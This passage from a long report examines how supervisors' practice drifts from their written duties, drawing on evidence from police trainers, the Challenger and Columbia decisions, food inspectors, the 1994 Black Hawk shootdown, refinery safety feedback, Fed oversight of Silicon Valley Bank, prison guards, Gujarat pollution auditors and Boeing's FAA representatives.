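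The researchers considered other explanations for the link between recruits' and trainers' use of force. Recruits of forceful trainers might have witnessed more violence, but the effect was no larger among the 24% who had seen force during training. Some recruits also kept working with their trainers, but the link remained when the researchers excluded those calls. They conclude that trainers pass on a lower threshold for using force. I would be more confident in this if the result depended less on the choice of statistical test. In the working paper, the researchers randomly reassigned trainers 1,000 times, and with full controls, 8% of the reassignments gave a result at least as extreme as the real one.

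Simpson and Kirk also studied Dallas, in *Is police misconduct contagious?*. They used records of more than 1.1 million emergency calls to identify which officers had answered calls together, and tested whether contact with colleagues with past misconduct was associated with an officer's own misconduct, but they describe their findings as null. The two Dallas results are compatible if a first trainer shapes a recruit in a way that a colleague at a later call does not, or if the use of force spreads more easily than misconduct. The null result is harder to reconcile with the large London estimate, and the size of ordinary peer effects remains quite uncertain.

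Frake and Harmon's study of the Chicago police extends the sequence to officers who become supervisors. The department gave each applicant a random lottery number, which determined when they could join and therefore their training group. Frake and Harmon compared officers who joined in the same year and had much the same instructors but trained in different groups. Officers whose fellow trainees had attracted one standard deviation more complaints during training went on to receive about 5% more complaints per year. The effect was largest early on and shrank over the first decade, but did not disappear.

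Some of these officers became sergeants, who monitored and evaluated about six officers each. Officers whose sergeant had a complaint record one standard deviation higher received 8.4% more complaints themselves. Chicago did not assign sergeants by lottery, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for trainees. But Frake and Harmon compared the same officers under different sergeants, and found no sign that commanders paired officers with sergeants who had similar records. The effect weakened once an officer moved to another sergeant.

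Findings about police officers apply only partly to delegated supervisors. These studies measure force and complaints, not whether officers carried out the checks their instructions required. Using force can also be within the rules, so a forceful trainer may be teaching recruits one way to use the discretion they are allowed. A recruit who shares a patrol car with a trainer for weeks also sees far more of a colleague's work than an auditor who visits plants alone.

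The Seattle trial of paired food inspectors is closer to this report's subject. Comparing scores made reluctant inspectors stricter, which brought their practice closer to their written duty. A principal may therefore be able to use peer influence to narrow the gap between practice and instructions, provided that some of the colleagues a supervisor learns from already follow the instructions.

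## How habit and uneventful exceptions move a supervisor's standard

In the averaging model, copying colleagues can preserve a gap between written and practised duties but cannot widen it. A supervisor's own experience can widen it, because when she makes an exception and nothing goes wrong, she has a precedent for the next one, which may be slightly larger.

### The Challenger decisions

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on returning boosters for years, and NASA had kept flying. On this flight, the seals in one joint failed.

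Diane Vaughan examined these decisions, her main example of normalization of deviance, in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and in a shorter article, *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997). The group whose standard shifted was made up of managers at NASA and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters. NASA's senior administrators relied on this group to judge before each launch whether the boosters were safe.

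In her book, Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps. It began with a warning sign, such as an eroded O-ring on a returning booster. NASA officially acknowledged that the damage might be dangerous. Engineers reviewed the evidence, and NASA then formally accepted the risk. Finally, the shuttle flew, and if it came back with more damage, the cycle started again.

The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings, so the first eroded seal was a departure from the design. The engineers accepted it because each joint had a second O-ring, which they believed would hold if the first failed. At later reviews, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, compares the engineers' record of past flights to an "elastic waistband" that stretched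 to hold larger and larger deviations.

The warnings were also less clear at the time than they seem now. After a flight with damage, several might return without any, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. In January 1985, a shuttle that had stood through three nights at about 20°F (−7°C) came back with the worst damage so far. Hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers suspected the cold, but they had no data to confirm it and thought such weather was unlikely to return. By the middle of the year, erosion occurred on every flight. The engineers knew that a procedure they had introduced to seat the O-rings properly would make erosion more likely, so they took the damage as evidence that they understood the joint.

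NASA once gave the joint its top risk rating, Criticality 1. It later lowered the rating because it considered the second O-ring a backup, and in the month before the accident it closed the problem in its reporting system.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at any previous launch. Their charts also showed damage from a flight at 75°F, and they had used some of the same data to recommend earlier launches. They had also repeatedly advised NASA that the damage was an acceptable risk. NASA managers challenged their argument, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation. The shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

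Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every rule for launch decisions, which makes Challenger an unusual example of a gap between written and practised duties. The written procedure required them to analyse the remaining risk before each flight and decide whether it was acceptable, and they did. But the procedure let them decide how much damage to accept, and that amount kept rising. Similarly, if the permit supervisor at the chemical plant kept making all five checks but gradually accepted worse gas readings, a manager looking for skipped checks would find nothing wrong.

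Senior reviewers might have noticed the change, but they got their information from the people whose judgement had changed. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that each level of NASA's four-level review depended on the project groups' analysis and ratified the evidence and conclusions they sent up. She calls this structural secrecy. The way NASA divided up the work obscured how serious the damage was, although nobody was hiding it.

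### How a moving baseline adds up

A small tolerance can have very different effects depending on what the supervisor measures it from. Suppose an inspector at the chemical plant may pass a pipe with pits up to 1 mm deep, and in practice allows herself an extra 2%. If she measures the 2% from the written limit, she will never pass a pit deeper than 1.02 mm. If she measures it from the deepest pit she has already passed, the limit after n decisions can be as high as

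1 mm × 1.02ⁿ

After twenty decisions, the pit depth she accepts has risen 49%, to about 1.49 mm, even though she has never passed a pit more than 2% deeper than one she had passed before.

This is the most her limit could rise, since it assumes that a slightly deeper pit turns up every time. But a run of shallow pits would not lower the limit, because the deepest pit she has passed is still a precedent. The order in which pipes arrive therefore matters. She would reject a 1.4 mm pit on her first day, but she might pass the same pit after passing a series of gradually deeper ones.

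The engineers were in a similar position. Vaughan writes that each of their decisions seemed correct and unremarkable on its own, and that they saw the overall direction only in hindsight.

A fixed baseline is not always better, because the written limit may be too strict, and experience can show this. In that case the principal can raise the limit deliberately, give a reason and tell everyone who uses it. With a moving baseline, the limit rises without anyone deciding that 1.49 mm is safe.

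### What a clean record can show

Each safe flight seemed to confirm that the previous decision was right, but as with the skipped site visits, a clean record can be weak evidence. If an exception causes an accident once in 1,000 times, and 100 supervisors each make it 500 times, about 61 of them (0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%) will have no accidents and may well believe they have tested the shortcut thoroughly.

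A supervisor would need about 3,000 exceptions without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 1,000. After 500, she could rule out only risks above about one in 170. NASA had only 24 successful launches before Challenger. If every launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. None of them took place below 53°F, so they were poor evidence about the risk of launching at 36°F.

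People also seem to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options that paid small sums. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real.

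In one pair of options, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned about the options only by pressing the buttons. The permit supervisor faces the same kind of choice. A site visit takes a little time on every permit, while skipping it usually has no bad consequence but on rare occasions has a serious one.

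When the rare outcome was a gain, a 10% chance of winning 32 points against a certain 3, only 20% of the students who pressed buttons gambled, compared with 48% of those who read the odds. The students who pressed buttons were therefore not simply fonder of risk. In both cases they chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its odds warranted.

Part of the explanation is that the students saw too few outcomes. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds imply. Some critics argue that this sampling error explains the whole effect, and that people weigh the outcomes they have seen quite sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

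The dispute affects what a principal should do. If supervisors have merely seen too few accidents, the company could show them accident records from a hundred plants. If they also discount the accidents they know about, better records may not be enough. The experiment is fairly weak evidence about supervisors, because only 25 students in each group faced any given choice and they had little money at stake. It also counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare. Most supervisors would never see a one-in-1,000 accident, so the sampling problem should be worse for them.

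### How food inspectors' strictness moves

Food inspectors make judgements every day, so researchers can study changes in their strictness without waiting for a disaster. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), a Harvard study, found that inspectors became more lenient during the day. They cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection, which compounds to about 12% fewer at the fifth stop than at the first. They also cited 5.07% fewer violations when an inspection was likely to run past the end of their usual working day. Ibanez and Toffel attribute the decline during the day to fatigue. They checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner premises until later, and concluded that this did not explain it.

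Each additional violation that an inspector cited at one establishment also raised the number cited at the next by 1.51%. An inspector who had just cited ten violations would cite roughly 15% more at the next establishment than one who had just cited none. Inspectors also cited 1.31% more violations when the previous establishment's record had worsened by one standard deviation since its last inspection. Improvement had no comparable effect in the 2017 version of the paper, and a weaker effect than deterioration in the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*.

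These effects are modest. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports an average of 2.42 violations per inspection across 12,017 inspections, so a 15% increase is a little over a third of a violation. The sample was reasonably broad, with 86 inspectors and 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018). The same article reports that better scheduling could spare Americans 19 million foodborne illnesses. That figure is much less certain than the effects on citations, because it assumes that the violations inspectors now miss are as dangerous as the ones they cite.

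A bad kitchen made inspectors stricter about the next one, which at first seems the opposite of what happened before Challenger, when damaged O-rings made later damage seem normal. The difference may be that the inspectors had formally cited the bad kitchen, while NASA had formally accepted the damaged O-rings. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad inspection changes the inspector's mood and lowers her opinion of how well local businesses comply. By the same reasoning, an inspector who has just left a clean kitchen will be more lenient at the next, even if that one is dirty.

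The study shows an inspector's strictness varying over hours, but not a lasting change. An inspector who is more lenient at 4 p.m. than at 9 a.m. may be just as strict again the next morning. But if she is more lenient every afternoon, that leniency is part of her practised duty, and restaurants inspected in the afternoon get a different standard from the one in the food code.

Inspectors may pay less attention as they return to the same place. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Jin and Lee attribute the difference partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit and partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about, so habit accounts for only some of the 27%.

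### Practical drift over northern Iraq

The Challenger engineers moved a standard they all shared. Snook's theory of practical drift deals with a different problem, in which several units adapt their own practices separately, unaware that the others have done the same.

His case is the 1994 shootdown of two Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Two Air Force F-15 fighters were enforcing a ban on Iraqi military flights there, and an AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station, was monitoring the area. A 1997 report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, describes the AWACS as providing threat warning and control to the operation's aircraft, including the Black Hawks. The AWACS controllers' written duty therefore covered the helicopters.

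According to an encyclopedia entry, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, however, Air Force investigators found that the crew did not think they were responsible for controlling Army Black Hawks or for making sure that other aircraft knew about them. Captain Jim Wang, the senior director who supervised the controllers on board, answered "No one is responsible" when the investigators asked him who was supposed to track the helicopters.

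In Snook's account, the AWACS controllers had come to concentrate on the fighters, which seemed reasonable to them because the helicopters flew low among mountains and landed often, and so kept disappearing from the radar. The Army helicopter crews had adapted as well. The rules required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters regularly went in first because waiting would have delayed their work. They also stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone, so the fighter pilots could not hear them.

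A coding error also kept the F-15s' electronics from recognising the helicopters' identification signals as friendly. According to Time's *So, Who's to Blame?*, senior Army pilots discovered the error only after they became expert witnesses at Wang's trial. This part of the gap differs from a shortcut because the people involved apparently did not know anything was wrong.

On most days these habits did no harm, because the fighters and helicopters had little to do with each other. On 14 April, the F-15 pilots believed they were the first aircraft into the zone, as the rules required. They found two helicopters, misidentified them as Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, and the AWACS crew did not stop them. Snook argues that each unit had departed from the written rules in its own work while still expecting the others to follow them.

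Not everything that went wrong was drift. The pilots' misidentification was a mistake made within minutes.

*Officer Cleared In 'Friendly-Fire' Shootdown* (Ruane, 1995) reports that the Air Force originally charged six officers. Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, one of the F-15 pilots, faced 26 counts of negligent homicide and two of dereliction of duty. The Moscow Times' *Dismissal in Friendly Fire Case* reports that a general dismissed the charges on the recommendation of the lead investigating officer. The Air Force had given the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, immunity and used his testimony against May. According to Time, this decision was part of the reason the homicide case failed.

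Only Wang went before a court-martial. The Air Force argued that he had failed in his duties as a supervisor by not realising that the helicopters were American. He faced three charges of dereliction of duty and up to nine months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* reports that his lawyer called him a scapegoat for a failure of the whole air-control system. The general in charge of the operation testified that the fighter pilots had broken the rules of engagement. After five hours of deliberation, the jury acquitted Wang on all charges on 20 June 1995, and nobody received more than a reprimand for the 26 deaths.

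The verdict does not settle whether the crews' practice had changed Wang's duty. The jurors may have thought it had, or may have blamed other people more.

### Accounts written after disasters

A common complaint about these theories is that they can make it seem that no individual did anything wrong if the whole organisation drifted. The outcome of the Black Hawk case illustrates this. Vaughan and Snook also both worked backwards from a disaster, which risks hindsight bias as well as the problem Dekker raised about studying only accidents.

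Vaughan replies that hindsight had mainly made NASA's managers look worse than they were. She told Columbia Magazine that she had expected to find misconduct, because the official inquiry seemed to describe managers who knowingly gambled with lives. She then used the original records at the National Archives to reconstruct the decisions in order. She points out that managers who thought the morning launch was unsafe could have delayed it until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She concluded that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct".

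Reconstructing events in order is a good way to show how warnings looked at the time, but it does less to correct for choosing a case that ended in harm. Nobody has written a comparably famous book about an organisation that kept accepting small anomalies and came to no harm. NASA's own history offers a partial comparison, because the agency sometimes grounded the shuttle for months over other faults, such as wiring malfunctions, so its engineers did not get used to every fault.

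The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is perhaps the best evidence that Vaughan's theory applies more generally. Insulating foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, and NASA had repeatedly judged this safe. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower priority than earlier cases. On Columbia's last flight, foam damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke apart during its return, killing the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalised foam strikes much as it had normalised O-ring erosion. However, Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its conclusion is not an independent test of her theory. The board also found that the foam case differed in that NASA had tolerated some damage from the start, having budgeted for replacing damaged heat-shield tiles since before the first launch.

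The board insisted that people must always take responsibility for their actions, but added that replacing them would not solve NASA's problems. Vaughan makes a similar argument. After Challenger, NASA transferred the managers responsible for the launch decision or let them retire early, yet Columbia was lost 17 years later in much the same way. She still holds individuals responsible, but places more of the responsibility on the senior officials who had promised Congress more launches than NASA had the resources to carry out safely.

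## How superiors and the people supervised reshape the job

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to a crowded launch schedule, although no written rule required them to accept more damage. Supervisors in other organisations also work out their superiors' priorities from what those superiors say and do. They need some cooperation from the people they supervise, who can sometimes make the job very difficult or remove them from it. Pressure from either side can change what a supervisor does in practice while her written instructions stay the same.

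### Formal and enacted priorities

If the manager of the chemical plant asks the permit supervisor every morning why a crew started late, and never asks whether she visited the site, she will reasonably conclude that he cares more about prompt starts than safety, even if he has signed a policy that puts safety first. The psychologist Dov Zohar distinguishes between an organisation's formal priorities, stated in its policies, and its enacted priorities, which people infer from what managers reward, question and ignore. Enacted priorities are clearest when two goals conflict. On a quiet day the supervisor can visit the site and still start the crew on time, so she learns little about which her manager would choose.

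Zohar measures enacted priorities by asking workers about their supervisors. One item in his questionnaire is whether the supervisor wants people to work faster, rather than by the rules, whenever pressure builds. He calls a group's shared answers its safety climate. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that an organisation's overall climate affected workers' behaviour only through their own group's climate. Groups within one organisation also differed, because supervisors had some discretion. Senior managers' priorities therefore seem to reach the shop floor through supervisors, who can strengthen or weaken them.

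Supervisors in dangerous workplaces may say little about safety. *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement* (Zohar, 2014) reports that in a study of 413 high-risk workgroups, only 19% of daily discussions were safety-oriented by the companies' own rules.

### Giving supervisors feedback

If supervisors respond to enacted priorities, their practice should change when their superiors start asking about something new. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) tested this in an oil refinery, a factory making pasta and other baked goods, and a dairy plant, with a total of 49 supervisors and 556 workers.

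For the first two months the researchers only took measurements. On each visit, they had workers in half of the workgroups note on a short form whether they had dealt with their supervisor in the past two hours, what it was about, and a one-sentence quotation. They watched the other half at work and recorded unsafe behaviour, such as not wearing protective gloves.

Over the next three months, each supervisor regularly learned what share of his reported conversations had touched on safety. His manager, who saw the figures for every supervisor in the section, told him how he compared with the others, expressed approval or disapproval, and set a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers received summaries, which also showed that output had not suffered. The feedback then stopped, and the researchers kept measuring for four months.

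| Site | Safety conversations before | At the end of feedback | Four months later | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery: refining | 35% | 50% | 70% | From about 20% to near zero |
| Refinery: canning and distribution | 25% | 40% | 65% | From about 30% to near zero, with housekeeping slower to improve |
| Baked goods | 54% | 68% | 68% | From 16% to near zero |
| Dairy | 15% | – | Nearly 50% | Down to nearly 30% |

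These are large changes, and supervisors in the refinery and the dairy plant kept improving after the feedback ended. Zohar and Luria infer that managers had redefined the supervisors' job. That is plausible, but they did not measure what managers did during those months, and a four-month follow-up can't show whether the change lasted beyond that.

The dairy plant is perhaps the most informative site, because its managers asked supervisors to improve safety and product quality at the same time. Supervisors talked more about both, but they talked more about quality than safety throughout, and workers' behaviour followed the same order. Extra attention from a supervisor also had less effect where following the rule was most annoying. Workers were slow to stop jamming doors open, for example, a habit that saved forklift drivers from stopping twice at every doorway.

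The three plants had no comparison groups, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. The baked-goods factory, for example, had a new majority owner that was already pushing hard on safety. Supervisors could also have raised their scores by briefly mentioning gloves in every conversation. The drop in unsafe behaviour, which observers recorded separately, makes it less likely that this was all they did.

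Two other studies provide better evidence of cause. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, gave similar feedback to the supervisors of 18 workgroups in a metal-processing plant and compared them with 18 groups that received none. In the groups whose supervisors received feedback, safety conversations rose from 9% to an average of 58% and minor injuries fell, while the comparison groups did not change. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly assigned supervisors to receive either two feedback sessions or none. Safety climate and independent audit scores improved only in the groups whose supervisors had the sessions. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that supervisors change what they do when someone measures it and their superiors appear to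 care. They are weaker evidence that supervisors would carry out a neglected check, because they mainly measured conversations.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

The refinery's managers told supervisors directly what they wanted, but examiners at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, seem to have picked up a change in priorities indirectly. The Fed was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day. In April the Fed published a review of its own supervision.

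Some of the lighter supervision was official policy. In 2018, after Congress relaxed the law on large banks, the Fed's Board raised the asset threshold for its more demanding supervisory programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The Board also issued a statement in 2018 on the role of supervisory guidance, and in 2021 adopted a rule confirming that guidance does not have the force of law.

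Other changes came from what staff understood their superiors to want. In interviews for the review, staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof before criticising one, and show that they had followed due process. The review found that no formal or specific policy required this. Staff had inferred it from internal discussions and from how people around them behaved. They responded by gathering more evidence than before, which delayed some actions and led them to abandon others.

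In 2021, for example, examiners told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about its information technology. They then dropped it because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. They acted on a prediction about their superiors, so the files need not contain an order to drop it. Staff also told the Federal Reserve that senior officials had worried about examiners applying large-bank standards before the bank reached the $100 billion threshold.

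The review gives other examples of delay. In three annual examinations in a row, examiners found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing another memorandum, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

It is much harder to show that signals from superiors caused these delays. Smith, Masters and colleagues report that Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision during the reported shift, replied that the review gave no evidence that changing expectations had impeded the handling of the bank. He has a point, since according to the review itself, the effect is difficult to judge. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40% from 2017 to 2020, but the pandemic accounted for part of this. The Fed's supervisory staff also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022,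 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The people interviewed were explaining their work after a very public failure, when pressure from superiors would have been a convenient excuse.

Some support comes from outside the review. Financial Advisor, citing several unnamed people, reports that examiners at regional Fed banks faced more questions about the time they spent on smaller lenders and that the bar for formal action rose. Some of these people may also have been sources for the review. Their accounts are decent evidence of what examiners believed their superiors wanted, but no comparison shows how examiners would have treated this bank without those beliefs.

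The examiners had 31 findings open against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compares their work to management consulting and argues that they needed to focus on the core financial risks, not to be "tougher". Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, made a similar argument in October 2026, and added that examiners had been unsure who could make decisions. She said that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 had addressed the bank's core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the Fed's own list, which includes findings on liquidity stress tests, emergency funding plans and interest-rate modelling. She may mean that these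 findings criticised the bank's methods for managing the risks but not the risks themselves.

### What the Fed's instructions now require

Since then, the Fed has written much more about burden and proof. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told staff in October 2025 to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention" to procedures and documents that did not threaten a bank's safety. They also said a new standard for formal findings was coming.

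*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo in April 2026. To base a finding on a threat to a bank's safety, examiners must conclude in good faith that a deficiency has already significantly harmed the bank's finances, or would create a "significant probability of significant harm" if not fixed in time. They also need enough evidence to make their estimate of the probability and severity plausible. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant. The vice chair can allow exceptions.

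The written duty has therefore moved closer to the practice that staff described in 2023. An examiner who waited for more evidence in 2020 was responding to an unwritten expectation, but one who waits now may be following her instructions. She could still wait too long, because the memo also tells her to identify threats as early as possible and get banks to act promptly. Both of the Fed's memos tell staff to consider whether their work fits the "overall shift in direction and posture", so they still have to infer some of what their superiors want.

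Sweet (2025) reports that banking trade groups praised the 2025 principles, while Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, criticised them. Barr warned against narrowing oversight, a warning that the title of Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles as Fed Governor Barr cautions* (2025) refers to. Bowman answered in a Federal Reserve press release (2025) that the Fed was sharpening its focus. Whoever is right, changing the instructions closes a gap on paper but does not establish that supervisors following the new standard would catch the next failing bank in time.

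In October 2026 the Fed also decided to group its supervisors into five regions, each with one accountable leader, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). That month it also made sound banks with assets of up to $6 billion eligible for examinations every 18 months instead of every 12, as Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) explains. In August, two other federal bank regulators had finalised their own narrower standards for findings, which National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* describes.

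The April memo also gives banks more influence over examiners. It says that once a bank says it has fixed a problem, examiners should normally rely on the bank's own internal auditors to confirm this rather than repeat the work. It encourages banks to report examiners who fail to follow the new principles, though it does not invite reports about examiners who ask for too little. Such reports may protect banks from arbitrary criticism, but an examiner now also knows that a bank can complain to her superiors if she asks for too much.

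### Guards who need their prisoners

Supervisors can depend on the people they supervise even when they seem to hold all the power. The sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey, for *The Society of Captives* (1958). The guards' written duty was to enforce a long list of rules on men who were locked up and constantly watched. Sykes found that guards often ignored infractions, and he argued that their power was weaker than it looked.

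Prisoners felt no obligation to obey, so a guard could not rely on orders alone. Force was a poor way to get a large group of men to wash, eat and go to work every day, and it was dangerous for heavily outnumbered guards. Punishments meant little to people who had already lost most of what they valued. The prison granted privileges such as mail and visits at the start of a sentence, so a guard had few rewards to offer for good behaviour.

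In Sykes's account of prison guards, a guard's superiors judged him by how smoothly his cellblock ran. They took a noisy, dirty block as a sign that he couldn't handle prisoners. He could keep his block quiet by overlooking minor offences in return for cooperation on what mattered most. Guards also grew friendly with men they saw all day and let trusted prisoners take over some of their routine tasks.

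These arrangements were hard to reverse. A guard who suddenly began enforcing every rule could expect trouble on the block, and prisoners could threaten to tell his superiors about the violations he had allowed before.

The guard's superiors wanted quiet and the prisoners gave it in return for leniency, so pressure from both groups pushed him to be lenient. The permit supervisor might do something similar if her manager judged her on prompt starts and the welding crews could work slowly whenever she annoyed them. Sykes's explanation is persuasive, but it describes one prison in the 1950s. He did not compare guards who depended on prisoners to different degrees, so we can't tell from his study how much of their leniency this dependence caused.

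### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The study of pollution auditors in Gujarat identifies a cause, because the researchers changed the auditors' dependence on the plants and observed the result. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. The researchers' comparison measurements showed that auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. An auditor who told the truth risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

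Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a reformed system and left the others under the ordinary one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

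These changes reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest report would lose an auditor a client worth $300 a year, and someone checks one report in ten. A false report is still worthwhile unless the penalty for getting caught is more than $3,000. If the auditor can't lose the client by being honest, a much smaller penalty, or a modest bonus for accuracy, may be enough to deter false reports. A fixed fee that covers the cost of real measurements also removes a reason for inventing them.

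Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a plant as meeting a pollution limit when it did not. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period. Their written duty was the same in both, but they reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system, where the terms of their work were different. This makes it hard to attribute the false reports to incompetence or dishonest character.

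The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the ordinary system, and the heaviest polluters made the largest reductions. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its toughest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. An accurate report therefore posed the greatest risk to plants far above the limit.

Because plants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the reform as a whole caused both improvements. It is weaker evidence about the separate parts, because the reformed plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. A principal who copied only the central payment might see much less improvement. The effect of honest reports on pollution also depended on a regulator willing to punish at least the worst offenders.

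### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Supervisors who work for the company they check risk more than the auditors in Gujarat, because they could lose their jobs rather than one of several clients. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to act on its behalf. At Boeing, these representatives check designs and test results against the FAA's safety rules. Their written duty in this role is to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

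The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor data had caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing modified the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft to compete with Airbus. Authorised representatives carried out much of the safety analysis and certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw.

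In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had put its staff under strong pressure over cost and schedule, and had tried to ensure that pilots would not need simulator training for the new model. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Boeing managers therefore had a reason not to draw attention to anything that looked new.

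The committee also found that some authorised representatives had failed to pass on important information or had put Boeing's interests first. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They proposed treating it as an addition to an existing system when dealing with people outside the company, and an authorised representative agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

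This is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. The committee did not compare Boeing's representatives with FAA employees doing the same work. FAA employees also faced pressure. Barkett and colleagues note that the congressional investigation found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certification. Moving the checks back inside the FAA might therefore have solved only part of the problem.

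Congress kept delegation but changed some of the terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, prohibits manufacturers' managers from interfering with the representatives' work for the FAA and provides for civil penalties. It also requires the FAA to approve individual representatives and to assign its own advisers to them. Boeing still employed its representatives, and an expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that the company's reorganisation of their management had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation.

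The FAA also took back the issuing of final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it announced that Boeing's representatives could issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The certificates approve individual aircraft, not designs, so checks at this stage would not by themselves catch another system like MCAS. The alternating weeks do let the FAA make the comparison missing from the committee's report. It could examine a sample of similar aircraft from both sets of weeks to see whether Boeing's representatives had passed defects that FAA inspectors would have stopped.

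## How courts decide whether the writing or the practice defines a duty

Boeing's representatives have a written duty to the FAA, but Boeing can influence what they do in practice. When a dispute about a job like this reaches court, judges may have to decide how much weight to give the writing and the practice, and they have no general rule for doing so. The effect of practice depends on whether the court is deciding if someone is a supervisor at all, if she had authority for what she did, or if she took reasonable care.

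### Who counts as a supervisor

The US National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions and bargain collectively, but it excludes supervisors. An employer that wants to keep a group of staff out of a union therefore has a reason to argue that they are supervisors.

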